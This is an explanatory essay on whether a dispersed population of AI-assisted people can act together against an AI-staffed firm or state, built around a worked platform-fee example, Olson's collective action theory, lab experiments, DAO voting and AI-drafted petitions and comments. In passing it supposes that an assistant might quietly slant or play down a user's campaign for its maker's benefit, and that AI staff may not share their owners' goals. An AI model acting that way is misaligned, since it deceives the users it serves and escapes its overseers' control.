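# Can Many AI-Augmented People Coordinate Against One AI-Staffed Organization?

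## What is the worry about augmented people facing AI-staffed organizations?

A firm or government that can replace most of its employees with AI systems needs fewer people's help, and some researchers fear that a small group of owners or officials could come to control far more than any such group does today. One popular answer is to give everyone the same technology. Its supporters reason that if each citizen, worker and shopkeeper has a capable AI assistant, no institution can gain a large advantage over the people it deals with.

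The objection to this answer is that well-equipped individuals still have to act together when they face an institution, and a better assistant does not automatically let them do so. An *augmented person* makes their own decisions but works with a capable AI assistant. A *dispersed population* is many people who share an interest but have no common body that can decide or act for them. An *AI-staffed organization* is a firm or state in which AI systems, often copies of one model, do most of the work under a few people's direction. The worry is that a dispersed population of augmented people may lose to an AI-staffed organization even when the people together have more at stake and their assistants are just as good.

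### The fear of concentrated power

Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which takes 1.5 million to run. Anyone in charge of something that size has had to persuade a great many people that the work was good, or at least tolerable. Dictators also depend on soldiers and civil servants to stay in power, as *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group might use AI to seize a state, points out. AI staff could remove this dependence on willing people. Ordinary people would also lose leverage, since a strike has little force against an employer who does not need the strikers.

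80,000 Hours describes several routes to extreme concentration of power. A group might seize an institution outright, or grow rich enough to buy or bypass it. The most relevant route here is what 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference, the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interest. Because people who would lose from concentrated power have good reason to unite against it, those who would gain have an incentive to obstruct them through secrecy, by lobbying each legislator individually, or through AI advisers biased towards the companies that built them. 80,000 Hours admits that this route is the least studied.

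In an interview recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, told Zershaaneh Qureshi that she thinks extreme concentration of power could happen even though almost nobody wants it and many of today's elites would lose by it. Change may come too fast for checks and balances that evolved over centuries to work at human speed. People may fail to notice it because deals and the capabilities of the best systems are hidden from them. War or unemployment may take up their attention, and owners of capital may profit so much from AI that they stop resisting. Some of these problems depend on who has the better AI, but people could be distracted or bought off whichever side has it.

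The fear is common among specialists. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in late 2025, over three rounds in which the experts could read one another's reasoning and revise their ratings. The panel ranked power centralization among the five most severe risks. It was also one of only five that the panel gave a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies adopt pragmatic mitigations. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a civilizational scale to things like democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures are averages of opinion. The threshold is also broad, so an expert who foresees a $100 billion loss and one who foresees permanent authoritarian rule are both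 predicting catastrophe. The estimate is better evidence of how widespread the worry is than of how likely the event is. The panel also judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned most of the responsibility to AI developers, governments and regulators.

The case against this worry is serious, and 80,000 Hours makes much of it itself. AI may be less powerful than expected, or AI systems that improve AI may not speed up progress enough for one developer to get far ahead. Competition may keep putting strong models in consumers' hands. Voters, the press and civil society hold power now and will try hard to keep it, provided they can tell what is going on. A would-be autocrat who doubts that AI systems will stay loyal may hesitate to rely on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, so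 anyone forecasting one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. The coordination objection is one reason why the most obvious correction, a large number of people pushing back, might not happen.

### The case for giving everyone the tools

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published the fullest statement of the hope in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He expects everyone to have a personal AI agent that works around the clock on its owner's goals, with free versions for billions of people. He argues that people's values conflict, so no single system could serve them all, and that safety has to come less from benevolence than from many parties with competing interests who check one another. In his thought experiment, a person with the only superintelligent lawyer would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone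 had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has far more skill and money. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business, where a single holder of superintelligence would break into nearly every system or drive out every rival, while universal access would lead to more secure systems and a livelier economy.

Many of the losses people suffer in dealing with institutions happen one person at a time, when someone signs a contract they don't understand or drops a claim because a lawyer would cost more than the claim is worth. An AI assistant that reads the contract and drafts the complaint for almost nothing helps in those cases.

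Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given a shorter version that April in *Our principles* (2026). He wrote that power over superintelligence will rest either with a handful of companies or with people "in a decentralized way", and that OpenAI wants people to have it. He added that, beyond giving everyone access, societies must make the key decisions about AI through democratic processes rather than leave them to AI labs alone. According to *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, from the news site The Decoder, his decentralization means access for users but leaves out a variety of competing suppliers, so that OpenAI can remain a central provider. Both men sell the technology they want widely distributed, which is a reason to examine their arguments closely but does not make those arguments wrong.

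Matt Prewitt of the RadicalxChange Foundation, who doesn't sell AI models, also takes the spread of technology seriously, but as one route among several. His *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy* (2025) looks at how power evened out after earlier breakthroughs. Some technologies became cheap and spread, as the personal computer did. In other cases the state limited the owners, as it did with printing presses. Late in the industrial revolution, labor and social organizations built up a counterweight. The adjustment could be slow and painful. Prewitt notes that living standards fell in industrializing countries between the mid-18th century and the early-to-mid 19th, partly because workers had become easier to replace. He thinks none of these routes would be enough by itself for AI. Openly available models may fall behind the best private ones, and a state that controls the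 best models may stop answering to its citizens. Collective bargaining needs bodies that can sometimes override what individual members want, and a dispersed population has none.

### Equal tools and joint action

Zuckerberg's courtroom example favors his argument. A lawsuit usually has two parties, each able to make its own decisions, so equal lawyers would put them on an equal footing. Many contests between a population and an institution are different. When residents object to a polluter, or customers to a price, the institution only has to make a decision, while the people opposing it have to find each other, agree on a demand and pay for the effort. Each resident's assistant may be excellent at pursuing that resident's interests, but it doesn't follow that the residents' common interest will be served.

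Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, a professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo, made a version of this objection two days after Zuckerberg's essay appeared. In *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (2026), he argues that equal access to agents does not give people equal power, because the companies that own the data centers still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost. He adds that climate change, pandemics and war call for collective judgment and action. Brandtzaeg also fears that people who take their questions to a chatbot will lose touch with the neighbors and acquaintances they used to ask. If he is right, wide access could weaken some of the ties through which people organize. His evidence links heavy chatbot use to loneliness and less socializing, but it does not show that heavy users organize less.

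A little experimental evidence supports this worry. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports games in which agents built on large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could contribute to a group or look after themselves. Some agents were prompted to favor the group and others to be selfish. With every model, the group's total welfare fell as the share of group-minded agents shrank, and the paper warns that deploying assistants in large numbers may set off a race to the bottom. The games are simple, and a real user could tell an assistant to cooperate. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that many agents, each serving its own user, will together produce good outcomes.

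Zuckerberg concedes that a lab with AI systems that improve themselves might come to command more effective computing power than everyone else combined. He proposes that labs and cloud companies collectively build enough capacity to stay competitive while still devoting most of it to individuals' goals. But these companies are rivals, and by his own account a lab that holds back on self-improvement falls behind. His plan to avoid concentration through wide access therefore depends on a few very large firms acting together.

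He also predicts that small numbers of people with personal agents will run companies at significant scale. He means this as good news for entrepreneurs, and it may be. But such companies would also be AI-staffed organizations, so augmented people with enough computing power may end up running the kind of organization that others are trying to coordinate against.

### The platform and its fee

Suppose a hundred thousand independent professionals, such as translators, bookkeepers and designers, sell their services through one online platform. Each has a good AI assistant. The platform belongs to an AI-staffed firm, where a few owners set the aims and AI systems do nearly everything else, from pricing to customer service to legal work. The firm raises its fee by $200 a year for each professional, or $20 million a year in total. A $2 million campaign would reverse the increase, but the professionals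 have no union or association when the firm announces it.

The reversal would be a *collective good*, a benefit that everyone in a group receives whether or not they helped to bring it about. The platform charges everyone the same fee, so a translator who gave nothing to the campaign would save as much as one who gave a great deal. *Free riding* means enjoying a collective good while leaving others to provide it. It need not involve bad character. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) describes its ordinary form in protest movements, where a person who expects enough others to take part does better by staying out. According to *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), the economist Mancur Olson argued that this temptation grows with the size of the group.

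A *principal* is a person or group on whose behalf an *agent* acts, as a builder does for a homeowner. This is the economist's sense of "agent". An "AI agent" is a system that carries out tasks by itself, and it may or may not be a faithful agent in the economist's sense. *Agency loss* is what a principal loses because the people or systems acting for it pursue other goals or lack its information. In an ordinary company, a manager may hire a bigger team than the work needs, or an employee may keep bad news from the boss. The platform's owners hope to lose much less, since copies of one model have no careers to advance at the firm's expense. But copied staff may not share their owners' goals, and much of the case for treating the firm as a single actor depends on whether they do.

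Each professional also relies on an agent, their AI assistant. If the assistant's maker does business with the platform, the assistant might play down the campaign without the user noticing. If the professionals hired an organizer, 100,000 principals would share one agent, and few of them would have time to check what the organizer did with the money.

### Agreement, willingness to pay, and speed

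The professionals could fail for quite different reasons, and a cure for one of them may do nothing for the others.

They may not agree on what to do. Some want the old fee back. Others would accept the new one in exchange for faster payment or better insurance, and a few would rather move to a competing platform. The campaign can't make a demand until they settle on one. AI may help them agree, and 80,000 Hours lists easier aggregation of people's preferences as one of the forces that might keep power spread out.

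They may also agree completely and still be unwilling to contribute. All 100,000 could say in a poll that they want the rise reversed, and the campaign could still have no money the next morning, because answering the poll was free and everyone will get the lower fee whether or not they contribute. Contributing can also mean giving time or taking risks. A professional who speaks publicly for the campaign may fear that the platform will show her profile to fewer clients.

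The professionals may also be too slow. A *decision cycle* is the time an actor takes to notice a change, decide on a response and carry it out. The firm's owners, with AI staff to watch the figures and draft options, might take a day, while an association that consults its members might take months. By then the firm could have replaced the fee with a different charge, and the professionals would have to start again with a new demand. This is a small version of Hadshar's concern about checks and balances that work at human speed. How much it matters depends on the dispute. If the firm keeps the fee for five years, a slow campaign still has time to win.

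## Why do large groups often fail to act on a shared interest?

Even if the 100,000 professionals on the platform all back the $2 million campaign and have time to run it, the money may not come in. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that self-interested members of a large group will not act for a common goal, even when they agree unanimously on the goal and the means, unless someone compels them or uses a *selective incentive*. This is a reward or penalty that each person receives depending on whether they contributed. Olson was disputing a common assumption among writers on trade unions, class conflict and lobbying that sensible people will work towards a goal if everyone in their group would gain from reaching it.

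### Olson's argument

Olson started from competitive markets, where all the firms in an industry would like a higher price for their product. A small firm that cuts its output to push the price up loses those sales, while nearly all the gain goes to its competitors. So each firm produces as much as it profitably can, and the price falls. The firms might then lobby the government for price supports, but lobbying takes money. Each firm faces the same problem here, because it would bear the whole cost of its contribution while every firm in the industry would get the higher price.

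Let V be the value of a collective good to the whole group, v its value to one member, and C the cost of providing it. A member who pays for the good alone gains v − C, so she will provide it whenever v > C. Dividing both sides by V gives F > C/V, where F = v/V is her share of the group's total benefit and C/V is the cost as a fraction of that benefit. Olson's example was property owners lobbying for a tax rebate, where an owner's share depends on how much of the group's property they own.

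She keeps buying the good until her share of the benefit from one more unit equals its cost, or F × dV/dT = dC/dT, where T is the amount bought. The group would be best off if she continued until dV/dT = dC/dT. A member with a quarter of the benefit therefore stops when another dollar would still bring the group about $4. Members with smaller shares add nothing, since they already receive more than they would have bought for themselves. Olson called this a tendency towards "exploitation" of the great by the small. He suggested it could help explain why large countries seem to carry a disproportionate part of the cost of alliances such as NATO.

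As a group grows, the typical member's share shrinks and fewer members meet the condition for acting alone. Olson sorted groups on this basis, and Wikisum's *The logic of collective action*, a set of anonymous study notes on his book, summarizes his three types. In a *privileged group*, a member would gain more from the good than it costs to provide, so she can supply it alone. In an *intermediate group*, nobody gains that much, but if one person stops contributing, the supply visibly falls or the cost visibly rises. In a *latent group*, any member can hold back without a noticeable effect. This matters because people who see a neighbor shirking can reproach him or withdraw their own contributions, but in a latent group they can't see it.

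Olson argued that in a large group, one member's decision not to contribute does not influence the others. One missing subscription among thousands adds nothing noticeable to anyone else's burden, so nobody changes plans because of it. This was his answer to the objection that a sensible member will contribute because, if she doesn't, others will reason the same way and everyone will lose. To the objection that people support causes out of loyalty and conviction, he replied that no major state in modern history has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, even though states can call on patriotism and a common culture and also provide law and order. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since a government needs large sums from nearly everyone every year, while a campaign may need a small sum once.

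### The fee campaign in numbers

If the campaign's chance of success rises in proportion to the money raised, from zero with no money to certainty at $2 million, a $20 gift adds 0.001 percentage points to that chance. The giver would save $200 a year if the campaign won, so the gift is worth $0.002 to her. The professionals together would save $20 million, so the same gift is worth $200 to them. If a victory lasted five years instead of one, the gift would still be worth only a cent to her.

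Under Olson's condition, a member gains by acting alone only if their share of the benefit exceeds the campaign's cost divided by its value to the whole group, here $2 million over $20 million, or a tenth. Each professional's share is one in 100,000. If one of them withholds $20 and the others make it up, each of the others pays an extra fiftieth of a cent. The professionals are therefore what Olson calls a latent group. If the same fee increase had fallen on nine equal agencies, each would have stood to save over $2.2 million a year, and any one of them would have profited from paying for the whole campaign.

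The firm makes one decision with $20 million a year at stake. If five owners split the revenue equally, each has $4 million at stake. The owners are then a privileged group, because any one of them would gain by defending the fee alone, even if that cost $2 million. The two sides have the same total stake and differ only in how many people share it. A firm with thousands of small shareholders would also have a free-rider problem, since each would leave it to the others to supervise the managers.

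### When larger groups can do better

Olson wrote that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." Most of the criticism has been about how bluntly he stated this. The rule holds most clearly when the good is *rival*, meaning that one person's use of it leaves less for others, as when members divide a fixed sum of money. A lower fee is not rival, because if another 100,000 professionals joined the platform, those already there would still save $200 each. Olson saw part of this. He noted that firms in a market want competitors to leave because sales are limited, while lobbying groups usually welcome new members, who can share the cost without reducing anyone else's benefit.

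According to Conlon and Pecorino (2022), in *Public good provision with participation costs*, a model by the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray overturns Olson's claim that large groups cannot provide themselves with a rival good. The model assumes that the more a person contributes, the more of a burden each further contribution becomes. Suppose members divide a fixed prize equally and the group grows tenfold, so each member's stake falls to a tenth. If the burden of an extra hour rises in proportion to the hours already given, each member gives a tenth as many hours and the group's total stays the same. If it rises with the square of those hours, each member gives about a third as many and the total roughly triples. A large group can spread the work so thinly that it is little burden to anyone. The assumption suits time better than small sums of money, since giving a second $20 is about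 as much of a burden to a professional as giving the first.

But even a small contribution has to be worth the effort of making it. Before a professional gives even $1, she has to read the appeal, decide whether the organizers are honest and enter her card details. Paul Pecorino and Akram Temimi added a fixed burden of this kind to Esteban and Ray's model, which a person can avoid only by contributing nothing. They concluded that provision must fall to zero in large groups if the good is highly rival, but that large groups would still provide less rival goods.

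Conlon and Pecorino show that the second conclusion was wrong. Their argument needs only rivalry "in the limit", which means that the benefit each person gets from any fixed total of contributions shrinks to zero as the group grows. A member of a very large group may benefit greatly from the collective good whether or not she contributes, but the difference between the two payoffs goes to zero. In a large enough group, that difference no longer covers the fixed cost, and people stop taking part.

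The fee campaign may well meet this condition, although one professional's $200 saving does not reduce another's. The firm's revenue from the increase grows with the number of professionals, so a larger population probably faces a firm willing to spend more on its defense. Suppose the cost of winning is $20 per professional. With 100,000 professionals, a fund of $100,000 gives a 5% chance of success, worth $10 to each. With a million, the same fund gives a 0.5% chance, worth $1 to each. The fixed cost also matters at the present size of 100,000. For someone who earns $30 an hour, a minute spent making the payment costs 50 cents, which is 250 times what a $20 gift adds to her own expected savings.

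### Thresholds and critical mass

Money and success may not be proportional. Some efforts, such as a boycott, fail completely until enough people join and then succeed. One person's part in them usually changes nothing, but now and then it decides the outcome. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, work out how group size matters in such a case. Each of n members decides, at the same time as the others, whether to pay a cost c that nobody will refund. If at least k members pay, everyone receives a benefit worth 1. The members are all alike and have no way to arrange who pays, so each pays with the same probability p. A member is indifferent between paying and not paying when the chance that her payment is decisive equals its cost:

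(n − 1 choose k − 1) × pᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = c

The left side is the probability that exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 members pay, which is the only case in which her payment makes a difference.

When a group needs at least two payers but not everyone, it is always an equilibrium for everyone to refuse, meaning that no one can do better by changing course alone. Nöldeke and Peña therefore study the group's best equilibrium. They prove that the probability of paying, the probability of success and each member's expected payoff all fall as the group grows. In one of their examples, the group needs six payers and the cost is a fifth of the benefit. Groups of up to 22 have some chance of success, but in a group of 23 nobody pays. When the cost is low enough, the chance of success levels off as the group grows. By their formula, it levels off at about 72% if the group needs only two payers at that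 same cost.

That last result holds the number of payers fixed while the group grows, which does not fit the platform's professionals. Suppose their campaign succeeds only if half of them give $40 each, and success would save every professional $200. One person's payment decides the outcome only if exactly 49,999 others pay. Even if each of the others pays with the most favorable probability, the chance of that is about 0.25%, so paying $40 adds about 50 cents to the payer's expected savings. Under the proportional assumption it would add less than half a cent. The threshold helps a great deal but still leaves the expected return far below $40. The same game also has equilibria in which exactly 50,000 people pay. Each payer is then indispensable and gains by spending $40 to save $200, but somebody would have to pick the 50,000 and convince them all that the others will pay.

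The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell argued that collective action often depends on a *critical mass*, a small number of people with unusually strong interests or large resources. A bigger and more varied population is more likely to contain such people, so a large group can be better placed to act than a small one if the cost of the good does not rise with the number of people who enjoy it. Olson had allowed for part of this, arguing that a group with unequal members is more likely to get at least some of what it wants.

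If 20 agencies each ran 1,000 of the accounts on the platform, together they would save $4 million a year, enough to pay the campaign's whole $2 million bill at $100,000 each and keep the other $2 million. Each might still try to leave the bill to the others, but in a group of 20 they can tell who has paid. The other 80,000 account holders would benefit without paying, which need not be a problem. The danger is that the large members' interests may diverge from those of the small ones. The firm could offer the agencies a private discount, which would cost it at most $4 million a year and leave the remaining accounts without their critical mass.

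### What happens in the laboratory

Economists have tested the effect of group size by paying people to play a game with the same structure. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, found that larger groups were less efficient when each member's return from a contribution fell as the group grew. When that return stayed the same, groups of ten did no worse than groups of four. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, extended the test to groups of 40 and 100.

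Their study comprised 87 experiments with 1,908 students, most of them in groups that played ten rounds. Each player received 50 tokens per round and earned one cent for every token kept. A token placed in the group account earned more than a cent in total, but the members split the proceeds equally, whether or not they had contributed. A contributor got back only 0.75, 0.30 or 0.03 cents per token, so a player who cared only about money would give nothing. Because paying 100 players is expensive, 77 of the experiments spread the rounds over days or weeks and rewarded players with up to three points on their course grade. Anyone who failed to enter a decision in these experiments counted as giving nothing. The other ten experiments took place in a single sitting for cash.

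At a return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger fraction of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, group size made no discernible difference. In the groups of 100, players contributed roughly 30% to 40% of all tokens in the later rounds. By the tenth round, just under 40% of players gave nothing, while 15% to 20% gave everything. Course credit rewards do not seem to explain the generosity, because three groups of 40 who played for cash gave more than those who played for grades.

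This contradicts any simple rule that larger groups free ride more. It contradicts Olson's own argument less, because the group account becomes far more productive as the group grows if the giver's return stays constant. A token was worth a total of 1.2 cents to a group of 4 and 30 cents to a group of 100. When Isaac and colleagues cut the giver's return to 0.03 in groups of 40, contributions fell over the rounds to the low levels of small groups with a return of 0.30.

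They tentatively suggest that a player may give partly to encourage others, and will be more willing to do so if the others need to give only a little for her to come out ahead. The table gives their figures in dollars and adds the fee campaign, under the proportional assumption, for comparison.

| Group | Giver's return per $1 | Group's return per $1 | Average gift from each other member, per $1 given, for the giver to break even | Contributions |
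|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 players | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.78 | Lower |
| 10 players | $0.30 | $3 | $0.26 | Lower |
| 40 players | $0.30 | $12 | $0.06 | Higher |
| 100 players | $0.30 | $30 | $0.02 | Higher |
| 40 players | $0.03 | $1.20 | $0.83 | Low, and falling over the rounds |
| 100,000 professionals | $0.0001 | $10 | $0.10 | Untested |

The last row can support opposite forecasts. The giver's return is 300 times smaller than the lowest that Isaac and colleagues tried, which suggests that hardly anyone would give. The break-even column is more encouraging than it was for the small groups at 0.30, because a professional who gives $20 breaks even if the others give $2 on average. But this would persuade her to give only if she believed that her gift would encourage others. A student in a group of 100 who gave all 50 tokens controlled 1% of what the group could give, and the gift would show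 in the total on the next screen. A $20 gift to the campaign is a thousandth of 1% of the target, too little for anyone to notice.

Contributions also tend to fall over time. In groups of ten at a return of 0.30, with experienced players and 40 rounds, average contributions fell from 57.5% of tokens to 6.8%. In a group that played 60 rounds, they fell from 51% to 19.2%. The decline was slower when more rounds remained, which fits the idea that people give in the hope that others will give in response. Some players still gave in the final round, when others could no longer respond, and Isaac and colleagues suggest that fairness or the pleasure of giving is the likely reason.

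The students had advantages that a campaign lacks, because somebody had already recruited them, explained the payoffs and guaranteed how the proceeds would be divided. Getting people to join such an arrangement is itself a problem. Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, found that the range of conditions under which everyone would choose to join a standard cost-sharing scheme narrows and eventually disappears as the group grows.

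### Which of Olson's claims survive

Olson's central claim still holds. A shared interest, even one everybody recognizes, does not by itself give a member of a large group enough reason to contribute. In Esteban and Ray's model, many people each give a little, but a small fixed cost of taking part can prevent this. Laboratory results also support Olson's claim that voluntary groups provide too little, since the groups fell short of the full contributions that would have earned them the most.

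Olson's rule that larger groups do worse holds when a member's contribution makes less difference to her own outcome as the group grows, especially if taking part requires a fixed amount of time, effort or money. Disputes with an institution often meet this condition, because the institution has more at stake when it charges more people. The rule can reverse when one member's use of the benefit leaves no less for the others and winning takes about the same total resources for a large group as for a small one, especially if a few members care much more than the rest.

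His prediction that self-interested people will contribute nothing is a poor guide to what people do, and partial giving has value. If one professional in 20 gave $20, the campaign would have $100,000 and a 5% chance of saving the group $20 million. The expected gain would be $1 million, ten times what the givers spent. The firm would still have a 95% chance of keeping its fee, and its owners could defend it without relying on anyone's generosity.

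## Does giving everyone a capable AI make a large group easier to organize?

A capable assistant would do much of the work of the fee campaign. It could spot the increase, find other professionals who object, draft a demand and arrange a meeting. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, describe similar help for people who deal with public agencies. AI agents can explain rules in plain language, watch for benefits a person has never heard of, write legal text, track deadlines and handle the follow-up calls that wear people down.

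But no assistant can make a $20 gift cost less than $20, and some other costs stay with the user too.

| Cost to one professional | What an assistant can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what is at stake | Notice the fee rise and work out that it costs her $200 a year | Reading the alert |
| Finding allies | Search forums and contact other users' assistants | Letting others know that she objects |
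| Writing | Draft letters, complaints and a list of demands | Supplying and checking the facts |
| Scheduling | Find a time, send reminders, keep minutes | Turning up |
| Paying | Fill in the form | The $20 |
| Taking risks | Warn her about likely retaliation | The platform may show her profile to fewer clients |
| Giving up a private advantage | Nothing | Any special deal she turns down to stay with the others |

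If a good assistant can negotiate a private discount for one member of the group, she may have more to lose by holding out with everyone else.

Giving everyone a capable AI may indirectly reduce the risk of speaking out. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* describes the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people have different thresholds for joining in. At a party, one person will dance on an empty floor, another needs a few dancers first, and a third waits for a crowd. If assistants could tell each professional how many others were ready to speak out, the boldest few hundred might bring in the next thousand, and the platform would find it harder to punish thousands of people than one. Donations don't work this way, because the last donor gives up the same $20 as the first.

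### Rational ignorance

Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) gives the classic economic account of why people don't learn what is at stake. A voter who studies the candidates does all the work herself, but her vote almost never decides the election, so she would almost always get the same government without studying. She may therefore have good reason to stay uninformed, a choice known as *rational ignorance*, even when the result matters a great deal to her.

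Suppose the professionals vote on whether to contest the fee, and a yes result would certainly get it reversed. If the other voters are evenly split, one vote is worth about 50 cents to the person casting it, the same as one payment in a campaign that needs half the professionals to pay. If a voter's time is worth $30 an hour, that justifies one minute of study. If the others lean clearly one way, her vote justifies almost no study. An assistant that reduces an hour's reading to a ten-second message cuts the cost of her time from $30 to about 8 cents, so the message is worth reading in a close vote.

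She also has private reasons to want the message. An assistant that monitors the platform's terms can tell her when to move some of her work elsewhere, and she learns about the shared problem without extra effort. This is probably the biggest help that AI offers a dispersed population. But she has as little reason to check the assistant's summary as she had to read the original documents, so if the summary is slanted, rational ignorance will keep her from finding out.

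### Turnout in online organizations

Some online groups have already made voting very easy. A *decentralized autonomous organization*, or DAO, manages shared money or software through rules on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Its members hold tokens that let them vote from home. Yet according to *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), a majority of token holders abstain. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a comparison of DAOs that allot votes by tokens, shares or reputation, which found low participation under all three systems.

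Members of one DAO, Indexed Finance, nearly lost part of their treasury through this neglect. According to *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), many holders voted the proposal down at the last minute after a prominent member raised the alarm. They were willing to act once someone alerted them, which an assistant could do. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) proposes AI agents that watch for votes affecting a member's interests and either alert the member or vote on preset instructions, and it predicts that low participation would disappear. On the UOMI Network, agents already cast token holders' votes under predefined rules, according to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026).

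There are few estimates of this effect. *QOC DAO* (2025) cites a simulation in which AI advice could raise turnout by about 40%. If that is a relative increase, a DAO with 10% turnout would reach 14%. A simulation is also weaker evidence than a real vote.

Higher turnout may also change little. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* finds that the ten largest holders have more than half the votes in 39 of the DAOs it covers (81%). A small holder who doesn't vote may therefore be right that her vote matters little. Delegation, in which holders lend their votes to someone more active, tends to concentrate power further, and AI delegates could do the same if thousands of holders relied on one model. *Toward Web 4.0* warns that a few sophisticated agents could dominate, and notes that no DAO currently caps the share of votes that AI agents may hold.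 A DAO's members are also deciding how to spend money the treasury already has, while the professionals still have to raise theirs.

### The fee campaign at a tenth of the price

Suppose AI cuts the cost of the campaign from $2 million to $200,000 and the firm's defense gets no better. Under the proportional assumption, each dollar now buys ten times as much chance of winning, but it still returns only a tenth of a cent to the giver, so a $20 gift returns 2 cents. She would pay for the whole campaign herself only if it cost less than the $200 she stands to save, and it still costs a thousand times that.

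The lower price matters more to large members. A member with more than 1,000 accounts would now gain by paying for the campaign alone, where before it needed more than 10,000. An agency with 1,000 accounts would break even alone. Two such agencies could split the bill and each come out $100,000 ahead in the first year, whereas previously an agency that size needed a dozen partners to fund the campaign.

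AI can also make some collective goods so cheap that one ordinary member will supply them. Suppose a single well-argued complaint to a regulator would reverse the fee and save each member $200, but writing it takes $100 worth of a professional's time. Each member would prefer that somebody else wrote it. In the game that Nöldeke and Peña analyze, when one contributor is enough and the group is large, the chance that nobody acts is roughly the cost of acting divided by each member's benefit, which is 50% here. If an AI assistant cuts the cost to $10, that chance falls to 5%.

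Making action easier seems to bring out people of this kind. Schmitz and colleagues cite a finding that an app for requesting city services in Boston led to 33% more reports. There is also evidence that a single good submission can influence a decision. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on proposed US federal rules and used language models to match the claims in them to changes in the final text. Agencies took wording directly from 10.8% of the comments matched to provisions they modified, and from 26% of those matched to provisions they added. Similar wording does not prove that the comment caused the change, but it suggests that officials use specific, usable text.

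The same work gives a reason not to leave the writing entirely to an assistant. When Spangher and colleagues asked language models for feedback on proposed rules, only 18% to 30% of it matched points that human commenters had made. The models' criticisms were broad, with few citations or accounts of experience. Most models agreed most often with government commenters and least often with labor unions, and one agreed with only 26% of the unions' claims. A professional may do better than these tests suggest if she gives her assistant the details of her own case, but a one-line prompt may produce a comment that officials have no use for.

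### Earlier falls in the cost of communication

Social media had already made it much easier to spread a cause. *The Logic of Connective Action* (2012), by the political scientists Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg, argues that many people who would never join an organization will pass on a cause in their own words, as supporters of the Occupy protests did with the slogan "We are the 99 percent". Sharing a cause this way lets people express themselves to friends, so it can be its own reward and needs no selective incentive. This is an exception to Olson's argument, but it applies better to posting and marching than to paying dues or sitting through months of negotiation.

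The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that the slow work of organizing teaches people to make decisions together, as it did for those who spent months arranging the 1963 March on Washington. The protesters who filled Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013 assembled within days, but they had no accepted way to choose negotiators or change tactics when circumstances changed. If AI assistants take over the logistics, a campaign might be well scheduled, but its members might never have settled a disagreement with one another.

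The most direct evidence about AI comes from Change.org, a website where people start and sign petitions. In 2023 the company introduced a tool that turned a short description into a full draft. The tool reached the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses that gap to compare the countries. The paper estimates that writers with access to the tool used it for over half of their petitions. The median petition became 49% longer, and independent raters judged petitions from the AI period better written and more persuasive.

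The petitions did no better. The share that received at least one comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, though the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the share that reached ten signatures did not improve. The tool also did not bring in more writers. Good writing had predicted a petition's success before the launch, but afterwards it did so only weakly or not at all.

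Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may lack substance, that readers may suspect AI, or that people feel less inclined to promote a petition they did not write, but they could not test which explanation was right. A current model would write better than the 2023 model used, but raters already preferred the AI-era text, so writing was probably not what held most petitions back. A petition needs someone to take it to friends and local groups, which the tool did not do.

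### What a cheap letter is worth

A letter to an official used to show that its writer cared enough to spend time on it. Suppose a letter takes half an hour to write by hand and 12 seconds with an assistant. If people's time is worth $30 an hour, 20,000 handwritten letters take $300,000 worth of time, and 20,000 AI-drafted ones take $2,000 worth. An official who can't tell them apart has to discount them all, including the ones written by hand.

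In June 2025 the air pollution authority for much of Southern California received more than 20,000 emails opposing a plan to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It usually gets a handful of comments on an item. A consultant ran the campaign through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, staff contacted a sample of the senders, five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the emails. The board rejected the plan 7–5. Insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge any such rules in court.

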